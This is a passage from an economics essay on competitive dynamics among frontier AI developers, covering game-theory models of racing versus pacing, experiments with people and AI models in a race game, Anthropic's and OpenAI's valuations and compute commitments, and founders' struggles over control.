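Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model of two profit-maximizing companies. Each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, and can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it gets ahead, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits, and this risk may rise the further ahead it gets.

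The companies can pace themselves without any government if this danger is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is how fast a company's profits grow when it advances at full speed, and β is how much a rival advancing at full speed reduces that growth.

Suppose that g is one half, α is 10 percent a year and β is 5 percent, and that the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research. Profits grow by 5 percent a year if both companies race, and by 2.5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. The lower cutoff is the difference, 2.5 percentage points. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 2.5 percent, both companies prefer racing and no agreement to keep pace would last.

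The upper cutoff is 5 percent, the growth a leading company gives up when it slows to the pace of safety research while its rival keeps racing. If the risk is higher than this, the leader would rather slow down even if its rival never does, so constant racing by both can't last.

Between the two cutoffs, either outcome is possible. Both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to keep the race going.

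As in Gan's model, multiplying both companies' profits by a thousand at every date would not affect whether they race, because racing and pacing would both be worth a thousand times more. But faster growth raises the level of risk needed for companies to hold back. If α doubles to 20 percent and β to 10 percent, the cutoffs double to 5 and 10 percent. Companies facing a 4 percent yearly risk could pace themselves under the old cutoffs but can only race under the new ones.

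This objection to the abundance argument is separate from the one about winners and losers. The term α − β is the growth that both companies enjoy when they advance together. Drexler treats large shared gains as a reason for rivals to settle, but when those gains arrive sooner at full speed, they also give both rivals a reason to hurry. If β fell almost to zero, so that the companies hardly hurt each other, the lower cutoff in the first example would rise from 2.5 to nearly 5 percent. The two companies would then race at a level of danger where fierce competitors could agree to slow down.

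### Why the two models disagree about danger

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the other player deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. Holding back makes no one safer, so the danger doesn't affect the choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if one company slows down, its rival may too. The danger then falls, so the prospect of a worse disaster gives both companies more reason to be careful.

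The models also differ in timing. Tan's players make one irreversible decision. Fudenberg and Koh show that companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing, which requires a future in which to carry out the threat. An effect like Tan's cancellation also appears in their model when one company is behind. Because only the most advanced AI creates danger in the model, the follower adds none until it catches up, and it races to do so even when the leader is pacing.

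Frontier developers release new AI systems every few months and watch each other closely, which looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that expects its next release to settle the race for good is closer to Tan's. The abundance argument works best when rivals face a single leap into a much richer world, but such a leap leaves no later rounds in which a rival could retaliate.

Even with repeated rounds, companies can only retaliate against what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival knows nothing about the model. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a company that secretly races for six months builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Pacing can't last when the danger is low, however short the delay, but it can last despite any delay when the danger is high enough.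 If the danger is in between and never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the delay, so Fudenberg and Koh think companies might gain by committing to give them access.

### People and AI models in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them to play rival companies, and 340 people completed the experiment. Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

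The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they were tied. The winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser always kept the points from each round.

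When the maximum risk was 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe for nine rounds could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who never did, would win 100 points and keep them nine times out of ten. So even when the maximum risk was very high, players had a strong incentive to get slightly ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and found no difference. People's general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and their paper is inconsistent about whether people took more or fewer risks in that version.

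They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as if the rival had chosen Safe. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that companies respond to each other. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, after both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were significantly more likely to switch to Unsafe. In another version, which left out players' first-round choices, the effect was not statistically significant.

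*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Google Gemini models. Individual people also differed from each other much more than repeated runs of the same AI model usually did.

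A cautious score doesn't show that a model understood the risk. Pham and colleagues checked this with a small model from outside the group of seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37 percent about the current state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. Another test replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The model's choices varied with the story around the game when P meant "safe" but not when Q did, although the rules were the same. The results are so a poor guide to how an AI system would act if a company let it help decide when to release a model.

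The prize was 100 points in every two-player race, and only the winner could suffer the setback. So neither experiment tested whether people or AI models race harder for a larger prize, or whether they become more careful when an accident would ruin both companies.

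## What investors expect and what financing demands

AI developers find it harder to accept a small share of the market because they have sold shares at prices based on years of expected fast growth and have signed contracts to pay for computing power whether or not they use it. Most models of the race leave out these pressures and treat a company that slows down as risking only its place in the race.

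### The profit behind a price

A price-to-earnings multiple is a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. At a multiple of 25, a $1.5 trillion company has to earn $60 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic made $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026 in adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and some other non-cash costs. At that pace it would earn about $3.2 billion a year, so its profit would have to grow almost twentyfold to reach $60 billion.

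Investors also want a return while they wait. If they expect 10 percent a year and the company pays no dividends, its value has to rise at that rate, and the profit needed to justify that value rises too.

| When the company has to justify its price | Value it needs by then | Yearly profit at a multiple of 25 | Yearly sales if a quarter is profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1.5 trillion | $60 billion | $240 billion |
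| In 5 years | $2.4 trillion | $97 billion | $387 billion |
| In 10 years | $3.9 trillion | $156 billion | $622 billion |

It isn't absurd to expect Anthropic's sales to grow from about $81 billion a year to $622 billion in ten years. That would take growth of about 23 percent a year, and its revenue rose by twice that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The profit margin is harder to predict. In *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street* (2026), the economist Dean Baker complains that many people valuing the company ignore costs and simply multiply its revenue. In his example, a company with $300 billion in sales and a revenue multiple of 5 would be valued at $1.5 trillion even if its costs were also $300 billion.

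If the profits never come, shareholders can't demand their money back, but the share price would fall, making it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Managers therefore have to keep growth close to what investors expect, starting with the next few quarters. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the ten-year return for an investor who bought at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming revenue grew at Alphabet's best ten-year pace after the first year. If next year's revenue were $82 billion, the investor would earn between 2.2 and 4.5 percent a year, less than on US government bonds. If it were $193 billion, the return would be at least 11.4 percent a year. *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* (The Information) reports that when growth slowed in the third quarter, Anthropic's finance chief and other executives met major investors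 to calm their concerns.

### Two companies worth over a trillion dollars

OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Together with Anthropic's $1.5 trillion, that makes $2.75 trillion. On the assumptions in the table, the two companies would need combined sales of about $1.14 trillion in ten years. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran estimates that everyone who sells AI products and services now takes in a total of about $250 billion a year. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, Damodaran (2026) points out that the industry rests on the premise that customers will eventually spend trillions. If they don't, the two companies can't both justify their valuations, and one could do so only by taking most of the market.

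Both prices can be sensible today even if only one company will succeed. Suppose investors are certain that one will end up worth $2.75 trillion and the other nothing, and they give Anthropic a 55 percent chance of winning. Anthropic is then worth about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI about $1.25 trillion. Investors would pay the same prices if they expected both companies to prosper. A trillion-dollar valuation can therefore reflect either a good chance of a monopoly or a huge market with room for several companies, and only the huge market gives a company a reason to be content with second place.

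The prices may also be too high. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, argue that large markets attract overconfident founders and investors, who collectively overprice the companies until a correction comes. If five companies each persuade their investors that it will win 30 percent of a market, investors are paying for 150 percent of it. The paper's examples are e-commerce, online advertising and cannabis. In each case, the market could be as big as people hoped and most of the companies could still disappoint.

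In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). As the title suggests, companies about to list often make such claims. These figures usually refer to the total addressable market, which is what a company could sell if every possible customer bought. Anthropic's figure is more than half of what all the world's workers earn, so it is plausible only if AI can do a large part of their work and competition doesn't push the price of AI far below the wages it replaces.

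If the figure were right, though, it would support the abundance argument, because the $1.14 trillion in sales that Anthropic and OpenAI need would be less than 4 percent of the market, and neither company would have to dominate it.

### Anthropic lists and OpenAI waits

In October, Tully reported that people expected Anthropic to list at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. By November 10 the company was aiming for at most $1.4 trillion, counting shares it had yet to issue (Phalippou, 2026, *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*). Some accounts give a lower valuation, probably because they leave those shares out. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. This valued it at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, Associated Press; Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, Fortune).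 The public sale raised $81 billion, and suppliers privately invested another $26 billion, for a total of $107 billion.

On December 1 Anthropic's shares passed $110, up from about $82 a week earlier, according to Pejic. Less than two weeks after listing, the company had reached the valuation people had hoped for, about $2 trillion. But the gain of about $500 billion in a week also raised the profit Anthropic will have to earn to satisfy anyone who bought at the new price.

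OpenAI has put off its own listing. The reported reason in June was that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said the markets were not to blame, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). He was also saying at the time that the industry should pace itself to let society adapt.

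OpenAI has struggled to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When investors showed less interest than it had hoped, it lowered the targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By early December it had raised about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

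Pejic thinks OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than in the previous sale. An employee with an option to buy shares at $100 gains nothing from it if they are now worth $80, and may leave for a rival. The company also has to give up a larger stake for the same money, and suppliers and customers may take the lower price as a sign that it is losing. A developer facing a down round therefore has a strong incentive to impress investors before its next sale of shares, and delaying a model for more testing could make that harder.

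### Bills that stay the same when sales fall

Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power differ widely, mostly because they count different things. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the company agreed to $517 billion of commitments in the 11 months to August 2026, covering 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity it uses. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October and counts at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including leased chips. Tully found $630 billion in seven contracts, with 70 percent of that amount non-cancellable. By November, Ortutay put all computing and infrastructure commitments at $900 billion, with $70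 billion due in the next 12 months.

Customers have promised Anthropic far less, with only about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract in June. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that, to pay for its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provide a quarter of its revenue and that its credit rating is BB+, just below investment grade.

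Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon. Before the listing it had well over $100 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the $70 billion due next year is less than its current yearly sales. Ortutay writes that its spending plans could still use up its cash quickly unless it raises more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Both can be right, because more than $800 billion of its spending commitments fall due after the next 12 months.

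Fixed costs make a small market share dangerous. Suppose a company expects to win 40 percent of a $400 billion market, or $160 billion in sales. It signs contracts for $100 billion of computing power a year. Its other costs vary with sales and would be $30 billion at the expected level.

| Share of the market | Profit if it pays only for the computing power it uses | Profit if it owes $100 billion regardless |
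|---|---|---|
| 40% | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 30% | $22.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 20% | $15 billion | −$35 billion |

If the company paid only for what it used, half the market share would mean half the profit, which it could accept. But because its bill is fixed, it loses money if its share falls below about 31 percent. Its managers might be happy with a modest share of a rich market, but that wouldn't cover the contracts they have signed.

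If the market turns out to be twice as large, the company can break even with a 15 percent share. But if it had expected the larger market and signed contracts for $200 billion, it would need 31 percent again. Abundance makes second place safer only if companies haven't already committed to spending the extra revenue.

Payments that a company owes whether or not it wins can have a large effect on the race. In the main case of Gan's model, each of the three companies is sure of 100 even if it loses the prize of 300, and the hurdle for a month's delay is 8.3 percentage points. If each also had to pay suppliers 80 at the end of the race, it would be sure of only 20. The prize would then make up five-sixths of the industry's value instead of half, and the hurdle would rise to 13.25 percentage points, of which 0.75 would come from discounting and 12.5 from the contest.

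A company with too much computing power may be able to rent some of it out, if its contracts allow. A rival could plausibly be the renter, because a developer that loses market share usually loses it to a competitor that then needs more capacity. SpaceXAI, for example, competes with Anthropic and is also one of its suppliers. Renting out capacity would help much less if demand for AI fell everywhere, since every developer would have too much at once.

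### Why too much looks safer than too little

Technology executives have said openly that they would rather build too much than too little. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a July 2024 earnings call that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on the podcast Access in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that it would be worse to build too slowly and be out of position when superintelligence arrived.

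Building data centers can be a reasonable bet even for someone who doubts that AI will pay off. Suppose unneeded data centers would cost a company $100 billion, while having too few in a boom would cost it $400 billion in lost business. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of a boom is above 20 percent. A forecast of greater abundance raises the $400 billion figure, so a smaller chance of a boom is enough to justify building.

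The bet is safer for Alphabet than for Anthropic. Pichai argued that Alphabet could use any spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business, which includes search, video and cloud services. Anthropic has no comparable business that could use its spare capacity.

Much of the $400 billion would also be business that moved to a rival, so the industry as a whole would lose much less. Some of what a company gains by spending on research likewise comes at its rivals' expense. In the simple contest with a prize of 1,000, two companies spend 250 each and have equal chances of winning. If both cut their spending to 25, their chances would stay the same and each would save 225. But if only one company made the cut, it would win only one time in eleven.

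### What a slowdown would cost investors

If all the developers slowed down together, their investors might gain, because the developers would spend less on computing for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers, according to Kahn. If every developer had halved its research computing and Anthropic had lost no customers, Anthropic could have saved about $4.9 billion and quadrupled its adjusted operating profit.

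It couldn't have saved all of that, since it can't cancel most of its contracts. But it might have put the chips freed from research to better use by serving paying customers. Damodaran writes that a shortage of computing power was one reason Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. In the longer run, slower progress might also mean fewer new things to sell, and investors who had paid for rapid growth would lose money even if costs fell.

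Investors' reaction to actual calls for a slowdown is hard to interpret. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to pace itself, AI-related shares fell around the world on the next trading day. But Randall cites Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who didn't think investors would necessarily see the calls as bad news, because the companies weren't offering to stop using more computing power or training new models. This suggests that any calm among shareholders came from expecting little to change.

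The same doubt applies to Anthropic's successful listing two months later. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors therefore bought shares in a company that supports pacing in principle but has not promised to fall behind for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

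### Directors with more than one duty

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to weigh the public good against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things the company has to balance: its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the company's board.

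This gives the directors freedom to hold back a profitable model they think is dangerous, because shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit over the lost profit. Ortutay notes that the trust's influence could lead the company to choose strategies that don't maximize profit. But directors of ordinary companies also have a good deal of freedom, because American courts seldom second-guess business decisions made in good faith. Those directors can usually justify caution as a way to protect the company's long-term value.

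There is no sign that being a public benefit corporation has limited spending. Anthropic and OpenAI both have this legal form, yet Anthropic made $517 billion of commitments, and OpenAI spent about twice what it took in during the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are ordinary corporations, have also put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. This comparison is weak evidence because nobody knows what Anthropic and OpenAI would have spent under another legal form, and the ordinary corporations have much larger businesses to fund their investments. But if the form strongly restrained spending, at least one of Anthropic and OpenAI would probably look cautious by comparison.

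A public purpose can also be a reason to spend more, if directors believe the world will be safer with their company at the frontier. The duty to balance interests doesn't release a company from its contracts. If Anthropic's board decided that slower development would be better for humanity, the company would still owe its suppliers $70 billion over the next year.

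## Founders who want influence over the future

The people who run an AI company may want to decide how the world uses its most powerful AI. Investors and suppliers can't give them that power, so they have to win it from somebody else. They are competing for control rights, the power to decide what a company or technology does, as distinct from the right to its profits. Growth can make rival founders rich at the same time, but they can't both have the final decision, however rich they become.

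In the simple contest, two companies compete for total gains of 1,000, and each spends a quarter of the difference between winning and losing. Suppose each founder also values having the final say at 200. If the winner takes everything, each company spends 300. If they agree to split the money equally, they have no financial reason to race, but each still spends 50 to win the final say.

Abundance may even make people want control more. As founders get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, so they will give up more dollars for other things. With logarithmic utility, a founder who would give up half of a $1 billion fortune for the final say would also give up half of a $1 trillion fortune.

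### The argument among OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders fell out over control in 2017. They had started it as a nonprofit two years earlier, but realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power and began planning a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails while Elon Musk, one of the founders, was suing it. The company picked which emails to publish, but the most important one also appears in court records, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

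Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the new company. In mid-September he proposed a board with four directors appointed by him and three by his co-founders. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to perhaps 16 people, leaving him with 25 percent of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

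A week later Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. They warned Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that, but they feared he would change his mind as the company got closer to building it. They wrote that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him too, and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

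They also criticized themselves for not pushing Musk on control. They had been thinking instead about the money they might make in two or three years: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This fits the abundance argument, since the two founders expected a large enough share of the gains and so stopped arguing about the rest. But once they thought seriously about what success would mean, they decided this had been a mistake.

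Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He left in February 2018 and started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriching themselves. He sought up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of both men, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The damages would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control.

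At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Altman testified that Musk had first suggested taking 90 percent of the equity and had always wanted a majority, DW reported. Musk had said he needed control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk suggested he might pass it to his children.

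According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), however, Musk told the court that he hadn't opposed a for-profit arm as long as its profits were limited and it shut down once someone had worked out how to build AGI. Brockman's evidence also suggests that Musk's colleagues were willing to give him some power. Local News Matters reports that Brockman and Sutskever had themselves proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares, with 11 percent each for themselves.

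The court never decided whose account was right. After two hours, the nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The witnesses had strong reasons to remember events in their own favor. Musk runs a competitor, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion. The 2017 emails are better evidence because they were written before anyone had a fortune at stake in OpenAI. But they were part of a negotiation, and Sutskever and Brockman's comments about Musk's motives expressed a worry about what he might do later.

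### Giving away the money and keeping the vote

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separated money from control more sharply than OpenAI's founders did. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83, and would have about $4 billion left after the donations. Together the seven own around a tenth of the company, and will own about 2 percent once they have kept their pledges.

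The voting power of Anthropic's seven founders won't fall with their wealth. A company they jointly own holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. This share gives them no right to profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new stock. A founder could give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the group votes the Class F share.

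The founders have accepted some limits. They vote the share by majority, and if most of them can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share effectively decides who gets the other three seats. But the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders can't fully check how independent the trust is because the agreement that governs it isn't public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted shortly before the filing.

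Meta and SpaceX each have one person with this kind of power. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes but owns less than 15 percent of its shares. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Musk has extra voting power at SpaceX, which merged with xAI.

### What the arrangements reveal

The Anthropic founders have pledged to give away most of their shares. If they keep the pledge, it is good evidence that they want something besides money to spend on themselves. It is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because people this rich lose little by giving. Under logarithmic utility, going from $20 billion to $4 billion would hurt as much as going from $100,000 to $20,000, but it almost certainly hurts far less. Giving can also be a form of influence, and at the listing price the seven founders would be directing more than $110 billion to charitable causes.

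Founders may not have to give up much money to keep voting control, so keeping it is weaker evidence of a strong desire for influence than it might seem. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That may be because only founders of very promising companies can insist on keeping control. But if investors accept it so readily, a founder with only a mild preference for control would keep it too.

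Anthropic's stated reason for the founders' special share is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The founders had some reason to worry about investors. In June, before news of the share came out, Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law about pressure on the company. The share makes it much harder for shareholders to force the release of a model Anthropic's leaders consider dangerous, and equally hard for them to stop a release the leaders want. At Meta, shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety for years while the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

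Decisions that cost a company money would be better evidence of what its founders want. Anthropic gave up sales to reduce a danger when it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model especially powerful for cybersecurity. It also wrote in its filing that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. That choice is harder to interpret, since a company that wanted to win the race might make it too.

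Founders might want a majority of the votes because they enjoy power, because they fear what others would do with it, or because they want to do as much good as possible. Abundance affects each of these kinds of founder differently.

### Ambition

An ambitious founder wants to be the one who builds the technology or makes the decisions. Sutskever and Brockman suspected Musk of this motive when he insisted on being chief executive. A rival who offers such a founder half of a very large fortune is not offering what the founder wants.

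Abundance can still help if it creates more things to be in charge of. OpenAI reports that Musk said on a 2017 call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Abundance could pay for a goal like that, and someone who can afford their own city may care less about running a particular AI company. But the city won't be much of a substitute for a founder who thinks that whoever controls the best AI will eventually control everything else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

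### Better us than them

Other founders join the race because they distrust whoever is ahead. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The next year, Tom's Hardware reports, Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and explained why they feared the same of Musk. These emails are evidence of what rivals feared, not of what Hassabis or Musk would have done.

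Distrust also leads people to start competing companies. OpenAI's founders started it partly out of fear of Google, and people who later left OpenAI founded Anthropic and xAI. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a race with more companies is usually more dangerous, so founders who each enter to make AI safer could together make it less safe.

The contest model can include distrust. Suppose each founder thinks a dollar under their own control does a dollar's worth of good, and the winner controls all of the 1,000. How hard each founder competes then depends on how much good they expect from a dollar the other controls.

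| Good done by a dollar the rival controls | Difference between winning and losing | Spending by each company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 cents | 250 | 62.5 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 250 |
| 50 cents of harm | 1,500 | 375 |

Founders who regard each other as dangerous spend 50% more than founders who don't care what the other does with their money. Abundance makes this worse, because a hostile rival with a thousand times the resources could do a thousand times the harm. If the total grows tenfold, even founders who trust each other to do 75 cents' worth of good with each dollar spend 625 each.

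### Moral aims that never run out

A generous founder has no obvious point at which to stop wanting more money, even after buying everything they want for themselves. If it costs $5,000 to save a life, the first billion dollars saves 200,000 people, and the hundredth billion saves another 200,000, as long as there are still people to save at that price.

Opportunities to help people on Earth would eventually run out, perhaps quickly if AI made medicine cheap for everyone. But some people want there to be as many good lives as possible, including in places humans haven't reached yet. To them, doubling the resources makes the future about twice as good, however many resources there already are. A founder who cares about others in this way would therefore gamble with the future at the same odds as a risk-neutral company, even though a selfish person would want much better odds.

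It should also make them more careful about accidents. Shareholders can ignore any damage beyond what their shares are worth, but a founder who cares about everyone would count all of it, along with the good that the destroyed resources might have done. Brockman made a similar point to Musk in January 2018, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". How such a founder behaves depends heavily on how dangerous they think their own model is, and people who have spent years building something are seldom the best judges of its dangers.

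### When delay costs lives

The prospect of abundance can also make founders hurry even if they don't mind who builds advanced AI first, because the more good they expect from it, the worse waiting seems. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 2.5 million preventable deaths.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. For a founder who expects AI to save 2.5 million lives a month, a month's delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of killing everyone by more than about 0.03 percentage points, and by even less if future generations count too. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI can therefore still want to slow down, as Amodei did when he called for pacing in September.

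The calculation changes if waiting doesn't reduce the danger. A founder who expects rivals to carry on regardless may think that a pause would lead to more deaths without making anyone safer. But if those rivals would develop the same cures just as soon, a pause wouldn't lead to many more deaths either. To argue that their own company must hurry, a founder has to believe that it would get there sooner than its rivals or make better use of what it built, and the second belief again comes from distrust of rivals.

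### Dividing the final say

Two people can't both have the final say over everything, but they can divide up the decisions. One body can run the company while another chooses its directors, as at Anthropic, and a regulator can decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale. If the law took that decision away from every company, the winner of the race would control less, and each founder in the first example would value the final say at less than 200.

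Many founders might accept only a share of influence. Even Musk, whose co-founders thought absolute control was extremely important to him, wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was against them, "we should probably lose". But he still wanted at least 25 percent, and no more than four people can each have a quarter of the influence over one company, however much it grows.

Formal checks also sometimes fail when people use them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but within days he was back in charge and two of the directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats. The courts took until 2026 to hear a dispute that went back to 2017, and then decided it on a filing deadline. Oversight that works slowly, or only when the chief executive cooperates, is unlikely to reassure a competitor.

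Trust can do more than wealth to calm founders who race for moral reasons. In the contest, founders who expect each other's money to do as much good as their own spend nothing, however large the prize. Partial agreement also helps. If each founder values a dollar in the rival's hands at 75 cents instead of nothing, spending falls by three-quarters. Trust would not calm a founder who races out of ambition, because a rival with excellent values would still be in charge.

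Assurances might also ease the fear of being controlled by someone else, but only if they are binding. Musk assured his colleagues that his control would be temporary, but by Altman's account he refused to put this in a contract. Sutskever and Brockman asked for a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, whatever their intentions. They rejected Musk's argument that they could always leave, because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was close to AGI. An assurance therefore has to take effect early, while the person giving it still needs the others.

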